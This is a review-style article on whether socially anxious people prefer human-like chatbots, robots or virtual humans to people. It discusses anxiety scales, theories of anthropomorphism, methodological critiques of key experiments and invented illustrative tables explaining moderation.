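# Social anxiety, personality and the preference for human-like chatbots over people

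## Social anxiety, human-like design and the meanings of preference

Social anxiety is fear and discomfort in situations where other people may watch or judge. It ranges from unease before a speech to a dread that keeps a person away from most social situations. Its core is the fear of negative evaluation, the expectation that others will judge one badly. A chatbot is a program that converses in text or speech. Some chatbots handle tasks for businesses, such as bookings and returns. People use companion chatbots mainly for conversation, companionship or emotional support. Because a chatbot offers conversation with no other person present, researchers in psychology and marketing have asked whether it appeals especially to people who fear judgement.

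The claim that socially anxious people prefer human-like chatbots can mean two things. They might prefer dealing with a chatbot to dealing with a person, or they might prefer chatbots with a human name, a face or a warm manner to chatbots without them. The two are easy to confuse, but evidence for one does not establish the other.

### Social anxiety and how researchers measure it

The clinical form is social anxiety disorder. Barnhill, in *Social Anxiety Disorder*, an entry in the medical reference work MSD Manual, estimates that it affects about 3 to 7 per cent of people in a given year and 5 to 13 per cent at some point in life. Under the criteria of DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the patient must have had a marked fear of one or more social situations for six months or longer. The patient fears being judged badly: being humiliated, embarrassed or rejected,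 or giving offence. The same situations nearly always bring on the fear, which is out of proportion to the actual threat and causes significant distress or impairs work or social life. Many patients avoid these situations, but the summary of criteria in the *Canadian clinical practice guidelines for the management of anxiety* also covers people who endure them.

Avoidance can make the anxiety worse, because someone who turns down every invitation never has the good evening that might contradict the fear. Avoidance can also become so habitual that a patient tells the doctor that parties are "boring" and sees no link with anxiety, as Barnhill notes. In a study that asks people what they prefer, a stated preference for solitude or for machines may therefore reflect fear.

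Social phobia is the older term for social anxiety disorder. *Social anxiety disorder in DSM-5* (2014) lists the new primary name among the changes in the manual's fifth edition, along with a stronger emphasis on fear of negative evaluation. Many chatbot studies still use "social phobia" to mean a high score on a questionnaire, without a diagnosis.

One standard measure is the Liebowitz Social Anxiety Scale, from the 1980s. In *Guidelines for Using the Liebowitz Social Anxiety Scale (LSAS)*, Liebowitz (2003) explains how an interviewer asks a person about 24 situations. Thirteen concern performance, mostly things that people do comfortably alone but find hard in front of others, such as eating in public, writing while someone watches or giving a talk. The other eleven concern social interaction, such as going to a party, meeting strangers or telephoning someone they don't know well. Two of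 the social items, returning goods to a store and resisting a high-pressure salesperson, resemble the encounters that a customer-service chatbot replaces.

The person gives each situation two ratings for the past week:

- Fear runs from 0 (none) through 1 (mild) and 2 (moderate) to 3 (severe), and the person decides what those words mean.
- Avoidance also runs from 0 to 3, with fixed anchors: never, up to a third of the time, between one and two thirds, and more than two thirds.

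Someone who has a moderate fear of parties and stays away from half of them therefore scores 4 points for that situation, out of a possible total of 144. If a situation did not arise that week, the person imagines it. The interviewer is supposed to challenge inconsistent answers. A man who tries to avoid every party he can may still attend most of them, and his avoidance score should reflect what he does.

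Studies of patients support two cut-offs. A score of 30 separates people with the disorder from people without it, and 60 separates the generalised form, which extends to most social situations, from narrower forms. Yet the scale "was not designed as a diagnostic instrument", in Liebowitz's words, and ordinary volunteers often score above 30. *The Development of Explicit and Implicit Game-Based Digital Behavioral Markers* cites an average of 44 among 31,243 people from several cultures and 35 among 1,007 British college students. Its own participants averaged 59. In the non-clinical sample of *Facial mimicry and metacognitive judgments in emotion recognition*, 30 people, or 53 per cent, scored above 30. Volunteers may be more anxious than the general public, but hardly by enough to explain why half a sample passes the cut-off when only 3 to 7 per cent of people have the disorder in a given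 year. Researchers who split such a sample at 30 are comparing more anxious people with less anxious people, and most of the "high" group would probably not qualify for a diagnosis.

All these volunteers filled in the scale themselves. Liebowitz intended it to be given by an interviewer, but reports that the two methods agree reasonably well when respondents get enough training in using the scale.

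Other questionnaires measure somewhat different things. The Social Phobia Inventory has 17 statements about fear, avoidance and bodily symptoms, and a total above 19 suggests the disorder. The Social Phobia Scale covers fear of being watched during routine activities, while the Social Interaction Anxiety Scale covers conversation and contact. Liebowitz reports that the social half of his scale correlates more strongly with measures of interaction fear than with measures of anxiety about observation. Interaction fear seems more relevant to a typed conversation with a chatbot, since nobody is watching the user.

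### Wanting company and fearing it

People withdraw from others for different reasons. The psychologist Jens Asendorpf described withdrawal in terms of two motives, the wish to approach people and the wish to avoid them. A shy person has both, while an unsociable person has little of either and is content alone. Social anhedonia, a lack of interest and pleasure in social contact, differs from both shyness and unsociability. Barkus and Badcock (2019), in *A Transdiagnostic Perspective on Social Anhedonia*, trace it to finding little reward in company, whereas socially anxious people withdraw because they fear being judged badly.

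Brown, Silvia and colleagues (2007), in *When the Need to Belong Goes Wrong*, looked for these differences in daily life. They gave 245 American students a handheld computer that signalled eight times a day for a week, and each time the students reported their mood, who they were with and whether they would rather be alone. Students high in social anhedonia spent more time alone and wanted to stay alone. Those high in social anxiety spent no more time alone than other students, and when alone they wanted company as much as other students did. But they more often wished to be alone when they were with people, especially people they did not feel close to, who also left them feeling more self-conscious and distressed.

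This evidence suggests that socially anxious people want contact but are uneasy with people outside a trusted circle. If chatbots have a special appeal for them, it is probably stronger when the alternative is a stranger, such as a shop assistant or an unfamiliar counsellor, than when it is a close friend. However, this is an inference from the diaries of students who had no chatbots to turn to.

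In a later study, *Motivations for Social Withdrawal, Mental Health, and Well-Being in Emerging Adulthood* (2023), Sette, Pecora and colleagues gave questionnaires to 348 Italian university students, 90 per cent of them women, and used a statistical method to group those with similar answers. About 65 per cent were not withdrawn, 17 per cent were shy and 12 per cent unsociable. The remaining 7 per cent, whom the researchers called socially avoidant, had a strong wish to avoid people, little wish to approach them, and the highest social anxiety of any group. Some psychologists think that repeated fear and rejection eventually remove the desire for company. The study could not test that idea, because only three of the 23 avoidant students answered again three months later. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that every very anxious person longs for contact.

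Introversion overlaps with social anxiety but is distinct from it. It is the low end of extraversion, one of the Big Five personality traits. Costache, Frick and colleagues (2020), in *Higher- and lower-order personality traits and cluster subtypes in social anxiety disorder*, compared 211 Swedish patients with 138 healthy volunteers on a long personality inventory. The patients averaged 80.5 on extraversion and the volunteers 123.6, a gap of about two standard deviations. Swedish norms are a fairer comparison, because the volunteers had no psychiatric conditions, and against them the gap was about 1.3 standard deviations, which is still large. But when the researchers grouped the patients by their Big Five scores, only a third fell into the "prototypical" cluster, whose scores were furthest from the norm. So patients with social anxiety disorder are likely to be introverted, but many do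 not fit the textbook profile, and many introverts do not fear being judged.

Much the same is true of shyness and sociability. *Shyness and Sociability Revisited* describes them as independent traits, following work by Cheek and Buss in 1981. "Independent" may be a little strong, since the short scales in Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Shyness and Sociability Scales for Adults* correlate at about −0.50 and so share roughly a quarter of their variance. A correlation of that size still allows for plenty of people who are both shy and sociable.

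### Human-like design and the perception of a mind

Human-like design means the features of a chatbot that suggest a person. Monteith (2026), in the review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, mentions human names, informal language, jokes, a human appearance and even trembling voices. Some designers delay a chatbot's replies so that someone seems to be thinking and typing. Anthropomorphism happens in the user, and *On seeing human* (2007) defines it as the tendency to attribute human characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to nonhuman agents. Mind perception is narrower and refers to how far a user believes that a chatbot can think, intend or feel. A designer can add a face and a name without convincing anyone that the chatbot has a mind. Users can also perceive a mind in very plain software, as many did with Eliza, a text-only program of the 1960s that played a therapist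 asking questions.

Two theories explain why people treat machines as if they were people. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their co-workers at Stanford University developed the first in the 1990s, under the slogan "computers are social actors". They held that people automatically apply social rules to computers when a machine shows a few social cues, such as language or turn-taking. In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer gave more positive ratings than those who used another computer or paper, much as people soften criticism to someone's face. Participants in such experiments typically denied that they would be polite to a computer. On this account, people can treat a machine socially without believing that it has a mind.

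The second theory deals with the attribution itself and with why it varies so much. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed three conditions under which people anthropomorphise more:

- Knowledge about human beings comes readily to mind and seems to fit the object. Eyes or a voice can be enough to prompt it, as Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* explains.
- The person wants to predict and understand what the object will do. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a later chapter by one of the three, calls this effectance motivation. Someone whose computer fails without any pattern may make sense of it by deciding that it is being stubborn.
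- The person lacks a sense of connection to other people, and finds in the object some of the company that is missing.

Neither theory gives a single prediction about social anxiety. If people apply social rules to machines, they may also bring self-presentation concern, which is worry about the impression one makes in a particular situation. A more human-like chatbot would then be more frightening. The three-condition theory implies that lonely users should be quicker to see a mind in a chatbot, and loneliness was high in both the shy and the avoidant students whom Sette and colleagues studied. These users would see something that can keep them company but can also form an opinion of them. The findings that Monteith reviews are also mixed. People may tell a humanised customer-service chatbot more about themselves, but in some cases they give human-like chatbots less honest and more socially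 desirable answers to sensitive questions.

### Two preferences

Researchers testing whether people prefer a chatbot to a human have to offer both, or at least ask about both, and keep the task the same. They don't need a human agent to test whether people prefer a human-like chatbot to a machine-like one, because that only requires varying the chatbot's design.

Some studies measure neither. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support*, surveyed 159 adults and interviewed 17. Respondents with more severe social anxiety were more willing to use a chatbot for help with it. This does not show that they preferred chatbots to people, and those with worse symptoms may be more willing to try any kind of help. The researchers had also invited people interested in such chatbots to take part, which probably raised overall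 enthusiasm. The interviews came closer to a comparison, since some participants with long experience of psychotherapy preferred a chatbot to an inadequate therapist.

An invented example shows how far a study of design can go. Suppose that users rate one of two customer-service chatbots from 1 to 5, and that the average ratings are these:

| Invented data | Machine-like chatbot | Human-like chatbot | Gain from human-like design |
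|---|---|---|---|
| Low-anxiety users | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| High-anxiety users | 3.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 |

Human-like design adds 0.1 points for low-anxiety users and 1.0 for high-anxiety users. The difference between those gains, 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, is the moderation effect. Moderation means that one variable, here social anxiety, changes the strength or direction of another's effect. Researchers usually estimate it with a regression equation. Let *H* be 1 for the human-like chatbot and 0 for the machine-like one, and let *A* be 1 for high-anxiety users and 0 for the rest:

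rating = 4.0 + 0.1*H* − 0.4*A* + 0.9*HA*

The last coefficient, 0.9, is the moderation effect. In a real study, the researcher would also have to check that a value of this size was unlikely to arise by chance. The −0.4 applies only to the machine-like chatbot, which anxious users like less than other users do. Averaged over both designs, the two groups hardly differ (4.1 against 4.05), so a researcher who ignored design could conclude that social anxiety makes no difference.

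The table has no information about preferences for human agents, because nobody rated one. The high-anxiety users might have given a human agent 3.0 or 4.9, and the four averages in the table would be the same. The data therefore don't show whether people who like a human-like chatbot so much would like a real human even more, or whether they have found a substitute for humans. The same limit applies to real experiments of this form, such as Jin and Youn's on customer-service chatbots and social phobia.

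Mediation means that one variable affects another through a third. If human-like design led users to perceive more of a mind in the chatbot, and they liked the chatbot more for that reason, mind perception would mediate the effect of design on liking.

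## Socially anxious people facing a machine or a person

Researchers compared artificial and human partners for socially anxious people years before large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, could hold a conversation. They used animated characters and robots, often partly controlled by a hidden human operator. The technology is now outdated, but these experiments attempted to compare a machine directly with a person.

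### Virtual humans and robots before language models

Kang and Gratch (2010), in *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, recruited 108 people in the Los Angeles area and asked them to imagine they were looking for someone to share an apartment with. An interviewer then asked them ten personal questions, on topics such as what they felt most guilty about and their sexual fantasies. A third of the participants saw the interviewer, an assistant of the experimenters, on ordinary video. Another third saw video filtered to show only the outlines of the face. The rest saw a virtual human, an animated head and upper body that nodded and shifted posture in response to the participant's voice and head movements. An experimenter pressed buttons to play its recorded questions.

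Two coders picked out the statements in which participants disclosed something about themselves and rated how intimate each was. Someone's age counted as peripheral, a liking for shopping as intermediate, and guilt about cheating on a girlfriend as core. Kang and Gratch measured social anxiety with a shyness questionnaire, treating the two as the same concept.

Among the 36 people who talked to the virtual human, the shyer ones disclosed more. With self-consciousness held constant, a person one standard deviation higher in shyness scored about half a standard deviation higher in disclosure (standardised regression coefficient 0.48). Shyness alone accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in disclosure. Shyer people also said more words (coefficient 0.40). In the two video groups, shyness had no statistically significant relation to disclosure or the number of words.

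Kang and Gratch concluded that socially anxious people reveal more to a virtual human than to a real person on video. Their analysis supports a weaker claim, because they ran a separate regression in each group instead of testing whether the slopes differed. With 36 people in a group, a moderate slope can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

A more basic problem is that the experimenters told participants the virtual human was an avatar controlled by another participant, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a partner they believe to be a machine. They also told participants that the partner would see them in the same form, so those who faced the virtual human thought their own faces were hidden. Shy people may have opened up for that reason.

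Gratch and co-workers tested the effect of belief in health-screening interviews with a virtual human. They independently varied whether a person or software operated it and which of the two participants believed was in control. Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less reluctance to disclose and less effort to manage the impression they made. The real operator affected only ratings of the system's usability. This is good evidence that believing nobody is there can make people more willing to disclose, though the result is an average over participants and does not show how socially anxious people in particular respond.

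In a follow-up by Kang and Gratch, *Socially Anxious People Reveal More Personal Information with Virtual Counselors*, socially anxious people disclosed more to virtual counsellors that told intimate human stories about themselves than to counsellors with a computer's life story. Both kinds of counsellor were artificial, so the comparison concerns human-like design. People may well talk more freely when no human is listening and still respond better to a machine with a human manner.

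Research on robots began with surveys of what people would want. In a Japanese survey published in 2015, Tomohiro Suzuki and colleagues found that people with social anxiety preferred robots to humans in many everyday situations. A later survey by Suzuki, Yamada and colleagues (2019) also considered the robots' appearance and again found that some people preferred robots for many purposes. Most respondents had probably never talked to such a robot, so their answers reflect what they imagined.

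### A robot and a person as counsellors

The same group, Tatsuya Nomura, Takayuki Kanda, Suzuki and Sachie Yamada, then studied the question in a laboratory experiment published in 2020. The participants were 19 Japanese university students, 11 men and 8 women, with an average age of 21. Each student talked about themselves to a robot counsellor and to a human one. The robot, Robovie, is 120 centimetres tall and has a head, eyes and arms, but looks mechanical. The experimenters said it could understand speech and talk, though a person actually controlled it.

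The students also filled in the Social Avoidance and Distress Scale, which has 28 yes-or-no items. Nomura and colleagues split them at the median into 12 with lower social anxiety, who averaged 4.9 points, and 7 with higher social anxiety, who averaged 18.1. The session then ran as follows:

1. After ten minutes' rest, the student completed questionnaires on current anxiety and tension, which gave a baseline.
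2. The experimenter announced that the student would talk to a robot, or to a person, and the student immediately completed the questionnaires again. The rise or fall since the baseline was the measure of anticipatory anxiety.
3. The student talked for five minutes. The counsellor nodded, said "hai" (yes) after a two-second silence, and if the silence went on asked to hear more.
4. The student completed the questionnaires a third time, about the conversation itself.

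After a 15-minute break the student repeated everything but the baseline with the other counsellor. The order varied between students.

The more anxious students felt less anticipatory anxiety before talking to the robot than before talking to the person (p = 0.003). Their tension showed the same tendency but fell just short of significance (p = 0.063). Social anxiety moderated the effect of the partner on both measures, with significant differences between the more and less anxious students. Measurements after the conversation showed that students in general had been less tense with the robot than with the person, and this gap did not depend significantly on their social anxiety. Anxiety after the conversation was also lower with the robot, but only as a statistical trend.

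The anticipatory effect was large. For seven students to produce p = 0.003, the average difference between robot and person must have been more than one standard deviation of the individual differences. But small experiments tend to overstate the effects they detect, because a modest effect would not have reached significance. Seven students also can't be split evenly between robot first and person first.

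One apparent flaw does less harm than it might. The more anxious students were already much tenser at the baseline, which complicates any comparison between the groups. It does not affect the comparison of partners within a group, because each student had a single baseline and it cancels out:

(robot − baseline) − (person − baseline) = robot − person

Nomura and colleagues suggest that the anxious students arrived tense about the experiment, then relaxed if told they would meet a robot and stayed tense if told they would meet a person. This would mean that the difference came more from relief about the robot than from alarm about the human counsellor, although the pattern appeared only in the tension scores.

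The choice of human counsellors probably made the robot look better. Each student met a stranger of the opposite sex, which many shy 21-year-olds would find harder than meeting someone of their own sex. The counsellors had also trained to respond as little as the robot did. A person who only nods and says "yes" for five minutes can be unnerving, but this is roughly how people would expect a robot to behave. This could explain why even the less anxious students were less tense with the robot.

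### Fear of judgement with language-model chatbots

Larger experiments with chatbots have since examined a similar kind of relief, but without sorting people by social anxiety. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six experiments, with 3,341 employed adults in the United States, on emotional support after small hurts such as a rude remark. The first three measured fear of negative evaluation with eight statements about the particular supporter, such as worrying what impression one had made. This is close to self-presentation concern, which people with little social anxiety can also have.

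In two of these experiments, participants imagined that they worked in a university bookshop and had arrived late because of traffic, then listened to a recording of a supervisor being rude about it. They wrote about the incident to a co-worker or an AI system, and everyone heard the same recorded reply. The second experiment added a stranger at a support hotline as a third possible recipient.

In the third experiment, run in the summer of 2023, participants described a bad encounter they had had. Each sent one message and received one reply, either from a person or from a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model.

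| Supporter | Participants | Fear of negative evaluation, human (1–5) | Fear of negative evaluation, AI (1–5) | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined co-worker or AI | 600 | 3.45 | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| Imagined co-worker, hotline worker or AI | 1,099 | 3.17 | 2.80 | 0.34 |
| Real person or real chatbot | 448 | 1.74 | 1.39 | 0.43 |

The effect is moderate and consistent. In the live exchange, however, hardly anyone was very afraid of the supporter, human or not. Whether the imagined human was a co-worker (3.21) or a stranger (3.12) also made little difference. This does not support the idea, drawn from Brown and colleagues' diaries, that a machine should appeal most when the alternative is a stranger, although an imagined co-worker is not the same as a close friend.

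Raveendhran and Foulk found that the two groups in the live exchange did not differ significantly, on average, in stress, anxiety or negative feeling. There was an indirect effect, however: the chatbot lowered fear of judgement, and people with less of that fear reported less of all three. If the chatbot helped in this way, something else may have offset the benefit, such as less comforting replies.

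Two later experiments isolated the effect of believing that one is talking to a person or an AI, much as Gratch had done with virtual humans. All participants talked to the same chatbot, which used the newer model GPT-4o, but half thought they were talking to a trained hotline worker. In one experiment, with 294 people, those who knew it was an AI felt more able to express negative emotions (3.43 against 2.91) and rated the support as more effective (3.00 against 2.59).

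Raveendhran and Foulk attribute the relief to people's low expectations of the machine's mind. In a pilot study, 199 people rated on a seven-point scale how much they expected humans and AI systems to be capable of judging people negatively. Humans averaged 6.20 and AI 3.76. The gap is wide, but 3.76 is close to the middle of the scale, so people do not regard AI as incapable of judging them. Raveendhran and Foulk acknowledge that these expectations may change with experience. If users come to see more of a mind in chatbots, the relief could shrink.

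These averages also don't show whether socially anxious people benefit more than others. The chatbot might lower everyone's fear by the same third or half of a point, in which case social anxiety would not moderate the effect. To find out, researchers would have to measure social anxiety beforehand and test whether the effect depends on it, as Nomura and colleagues did with a robot and 19 students.

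### Sleep, social anxiety and the choice of an evaluator

Four experiments from 2026 come closer to an actual choice. *Sleep disruption increases preference for artificial intelligence* (Petrova, 2026) reports on this work by Xiaoyu Zhou, Yuxuan Chu, Liwei Zhang and Jianping Liang of Sun Yat-Sen University. They studied social jetlag, the mismatch between a person's body clock and the hours that work, school or social life impose. A common form is staying up late on Friday and Saturday, sleeping in on Sunday and having to get up early on Monday.

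Zhou and colleagues expected social jetlag to make people worry more about being judged badly and therefore prefer an AI evaluator. They began by assessing the natural sleep rhythm of 250 participants. As predicted, people whose sleep was out of step with their schedule were more inclined to choose evaluation by AI. Social anxiety statistically mediated this effect, according to Enikos' *Διαταραχές ύπνου* (2026), a Greek news report on the research.

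Mediation of this kind is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even when researchers manipulate the cause of the anxiety, the link between anxiety and choice is still correlational unless they also manipulate the anxiety separately. For example, tired people might be more anxious and, for an unrelated reason, more willing to let a machine handle things.

The choice in these experiments was about who or what would assess people. Companies use algorithms to screen job applicants, and some dating apps claim to use AI to assess profiles. Many people see such systems as consistent and objective, so someone may want one to assess their job application without wanting to confide in a chatbot. The experiments also concern anxiety that comes with poor sleep, which may pass after a few good nights, whereas social anxiety as a trait can last for years.

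### What people in general choose

Any special preference among anxious people has to be judged against what everyone else prefers. In customer service, many people generally prefer a human agent, as Dolan (2024) notes in *Why would shoppers prefer chatbots to humans?*, a report on embarrassment as an exception. For advice, *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a research summary from the American Marketing Association, describes a meta-analysis that found a strong "human superiority effect". An anxious person could therefore like machines more than other people do and still choose a human.

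The evidence on emotional support is more divided than the evidence on advice. Raveendhran and Foulk describe an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which AI-generated replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but recipients felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from an AI.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, examined what happens when people want support from AI but receive it from a human, or the reverse. Earlier studies had either assigned the source or given people the one they chose, and had generally found AI's messages as good as human ones or better. Shi and colleagues found that only people who had chosen AI rated its support as better. A high average rating for AI support therefore doesn't show that most people would choose it.

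Figures on chatbot use are also a poor guide to what people would ideally choose. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* cites an estimate that about 25 per cent of people use AI for emotional support, but points out that many do so because human support is scarce or awkward to ask for. Someone who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning may have nobody else awake to talk to. The awkwardness of asking is likely to deter socially anxious people more than others, so their use of chatbots is an even poorer guide to what they would ideally choose.

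### From relief before a meeting to a lasting preference

Nomura and colleagues concluded that socially anxious people prefer robots to humans when they anticipate an interaction. However, the study measured how anxious students felt, not which counsellor they would choose. A socially anxious student might well feel calmer about a robot and still ask for the human, since people often do things they dread, such as going to the dentist, because they want the result. In a study by Brown and colleagues, socially anxious students wanted company when they were alone as much as other students did.

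Relief can still influence a decision, and the sleep experiments suggest that it does when people choose who will evaluate them. Whether it influences their later choices depends partly on how the meeting goes. In the robot experiment, the advantage specific to the anxious students was detectable before the conversation but not afterwards. The human counsellor may have been less frightening than they had expected, or the difference may have persisted but been undetectable with only 19 students.

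If meeting a person corrects the fear, the preference for a machine should fade in those who keep meeting people. It could persist in those who always choose the machine, just as avoidance keeps social anxiety going. A lasting preference could then come from habit, even if the machine were no better at listening than a person.

Some evidence suggests that using AI increases people's preference for it. Shi and colleagues found that interacting with AI made people more willing to choose it again, whether or not they had initially wanted it. In a 28-day study of 981 people, conducted with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. These results are for users in general, so they make a lasting shift plausible for anxious users but do not show that it is larger for them. A month is also short compared with a fear that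 may date back to adolescence.

Nomura and colleagues proposed using robots in the early stages of social skills training, not as a replacement for people. Human partners would take over as the training progressed.

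## Customer-service chatbots and social phobia

Researchers who link social anxiety to human-like chatbots most often cite Jin and Youn's *Why do consumers with social phobia prefer anthropomorphic customer service chatbots?* (2021). Its abstract reports comparisons between chatbots but none with a human agent, so the preference in the title is for one chatbot design over another. The experiments with robot counsellors and AI evaluators, by contrast, compared a machine with a person.

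### More and less human-like chatbots

In Experiment 1, Jin and Youn compared customer-service chatbots that differed in how human they seemed. They call the human-like ones "embodied conversational agents", meaning programs with a visible face or body. *The roles of verbal socialness and visual anthropomorphism* examines this feature in counselling chatbots. Jin and Youn measured whether participants intended to keep using the chatbot and whether they would recommend it. Social phobia moderated the effect of human-like design on both outcomes, and consumers with high social phobia favoured the more human-like chatbots.

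The abstract gives the direction of this result but not its size. It omits the number of participants, average ratings, coefficients and p-values. It also doesn't describe the chatbots or name the questionnaire used to measure "high social phobia".

The abstract also doesn't report how consumers with low social phobia responded. They may have liked the human-like chatbot slightly more, liked both equally or preferred the plainer one, and any of these patterns could produce a moderation effect. A company choosing a single chatbot for all its customers would need to know which pattern occurred.

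The experiment had a between-subjects design, so each participant saw only one chatbot, and "prefer" here means a difference between groups rather than a choice between the two. Participants were randomly assigned a chatbot but not a level of social phobia, so some other trait could be responsible for the difference. People with high social phobia also tend to be lonelier and more neurotic, and the abstract mentions no controls for either.

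### A chatbot that resembles the user or makes up for a weakness

Experiment 2 concerned the fit between the consumer's personality and the chatbot's. Psychologists have two opposing ideas about fit, that people like partners who resemble them (similarity attraction) or partners who supply what they lack (complementarity). *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates complementarity with someone low in conscientiousness, the Big Five trait of being organised and diligent, who prefers a highly conscientious machine.

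Jin and Youn used competent and warm chatbots. They seem to have paired competence with conscientiousness and warmth with agreeableness, so a competent chatbot matched a conscientious consumer but not a less conscientious one. Social phobia changed the effect of matching, but only for competent chatbots. They conclude that less conscientious consumers with high social phobia would benefit from a competent chatbot, but one that is "too smart" could put off less conscientious consumers with low social phobia.

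The abstract does not explain why the result was limited to competent chatbots. One possible reason is that competence determines whether a chatbot can solve the customer's problem. A disorganised customer has more to gain from a thorough chatbot, especially if they would dread telephoning a person when the chatbot failed. A customer without that fear can simply call, and may find a very clever chatbot irritating. Warmth might please agreeable and disagreeable people about equally, so matching chatbots to customers on that trait would make little difference. But the paper's highlights also recommend warm chatbots for less agreeable consumers with high social phobia, which is hard to reconcile with a result limited to competent ones.

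A finding of this kind also needs a large sample, because it depends on the combination of the chatbot and the consumer's personality and social phobia. If 200 people were split evenly in two on each factor, each of the eight groups would have only 25 members. Jin and Youn suggest that the right chatbot will "help alleviate socially isolated consumers' social pain", but the outcomes they report are intentions to use and recommend it, which don't show whether customers feel less isolated.

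### Evolution or safer company

Jin and Youn explain their results through the evolutionary psychology of anthropomorphism and social phobia. Such accounts usually start with early humans, who depended on their group for food and protection. Exclusion could be fatal, so fear of disapproval was useful, and rejection came to hurt somewhat like an injury. Being quick to see people in things may also have been useful, since mistaking a bush for a person is much less dangerous than overlooking an enemy. On this view, a human-like chatbot appeals to socially phobic consumers because it engages an evolved need to belong.

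There is a simpler explanation, which is that a human-like chatbot offers some company with less risk of rejection. This fits the finding of Brown and colleagues that socially anxious students still wanted company, and that of Raveendhran and Foulk that people fear judgement less from AI. However, it does not by itself predict what Jin and Youn found, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a machine-like chatbot offers 1 unit of company and no risk of rejection, a human-like chatbot 3 units of company and 1 of risk, and a human agent 5 units of company and 4 of risk. Let *c* be how much a customer values company and *f* how much the customer fears rejection:

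appeal = *c* × company − *f* × risk

| Invented customer | *c* | *f* | Machine-like chatbot | Human-like chatbot | Human agent | Gain from human-like design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has little fear | 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Is fearful | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Is fearful and short of company | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Both fearful customers like the human-like chatbot best of the three. But human-like design adds less for the customer who is only fearful than for the customer with little fear, because a more human chatbot also brings back some of the risk. The design adds more only for the customer who is both fearful and lacks company, which is the pattern Jin and Youn report. The simpler explanation therefore also has to assume that socially phobic consumers miss company more than other people do. The loneliness of the shy and avoidant students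 in Sette and colleagues' study makes this plausible.

Researchers could test this by measuring loneliness alongside social phobia. If loneliness accounted for the moderation, the need for company would be the better explanation. By the same reasoning, a customer who has something to hide and doesn't want to chat should favour the plainer chatbot, as shoppers buying embarrassing products seem to do.

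The evolutionary account is harder to test because ratings of two kinds of chatbot cannot show where social fear came from. The account could explain why people need company and fear rejection, which would make it compatible with the simpler explanation. But it could also predict the opposite result, that socially phobic consumers avoid human-like chatbots because a human face triggers an evolved fear response.

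### A warm style and attachment anxiety

Xu, Zhang and Deng (2022), in *Enhancing customer satisfaction with chatbots*, provide some evidence that a need for closeness matters. They studied attachment anxiety, a lasting worry that loved ones will leave or stop caring. Like social anxiety, it involves a fear of rejection, but someone can be at ease with strangers and still dread losing a partner. Xu and colleagues expected customers with attachment anxiety to respond to a warm chatbot because, according to earlier research, such people often turn to non-human sources of attachment.

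The chatbots had a brand logo in place of a face and differed only in how they wrote. The warm version greeted customers, showed concern, paid compliments and wished them well. The task-oriented version was formal and kept to the task. In a preliminary experiment with 142 students, the warm style raised average satisfaction from 4.66 to 5.60 on a seven-point scale.

Two further experiments measured attachment anxiety:

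- In the jeans experiment, 185 people recruited online imagined that they were shopping for jeans and responded to a scripted conversation with a chatbot.
- In the hotel experiment, 147 students booked a room in a live chat that lasted about five minutes.

In the hotel experiment, the warm style added 0.65 points of satisfaction for a customer with average attachment anxiety, and each extra point of attachment anxiety increased this gain by 0.48. One standard deviation of attachment anxiety was 1.28 points, so the gain for customers one standard deviation above or below the average was:

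above: 0.65 + 0.48 × 1.28 ≈ 1.26

below: 0.65 − 0.48 × 1.28 ≈ 0.04

The coefficients in the jeans experiment were almost the same, at 0.67 and 0.47. The warm style made a statistically significant difference only above an attachment anxiety score of 3.13 in the jeans experiment and 3.30 in the hotel experiment. Both cut-offs are below the reported average of 3.88, so most customers probably counted as "high" in attachment anxiety. Attachment avoidance, a reluctance to depend on other people, made no difference.

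In both experiments, the chatbot's perceived warmth statistically mediated the effect, but its perceived competence did not. A pretest with 60 students compared the friendly and formal styles with a neutral one and indicated that the friendly wording made the chatbot seem warmer, not that the formal wording made it seem colder.

For each of the four variables, Xu and colleagues report the same mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum in the jeans experiment as in the hotel experiment, to two decimal places. Two separate samples would almost never match so exactly. The numbers fit the hotel experiment, where the midpoint of the two group averages is 5.51, the same as the reported overall average. Most likely, someone copied a table by mistake, but until the authors correct it, the jeans experiment provides less confirmation than it seems to.

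Xu and colleagues did not measure social anxiety or include a human agent. Their results make it plausible that a need for closeness explains Jin and Youn's finding, but only a study that measured both kinds of anxiety in the same people could show this.

### Matching personalities with language models

Jin and Youn's second experiment is part of a longer line of research on matching a chatbot's personality to the user's, most of it with scripted chatbots. In *Birds of a feather flock together*, a study of chatbots that recommend products, both extraverts and introverts were more satisfied with a chatbot that shared their trait. Language models have since made such tests easier, because a few lines of instruction can give a model a consistent personality in free conversation.

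Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, found support for the idea that people affiliate with AI that is similar to them. Participants, who knew they were talking to AI, had a written conversation with each of two versions of a model and rated each version on six statements, such as "I felt that they understood me". The average rating could range from −2 to +2.

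In one experiment, with 89 people in the analysis, GPT-4 wrote like either an anxious person or a calm one. On average, participants felt closer to the calm version (0.61 against −0.20). The more anxious participants were, the closer they felt to the anxious version (correlation 0.30), but anxiety was not significantly related to ratings of the calm one. Anxious participants may only have disliked the anxious version less than others did, rather than preferred it to the calm one. The questionnaire measured general anxiety, not social anxiety.

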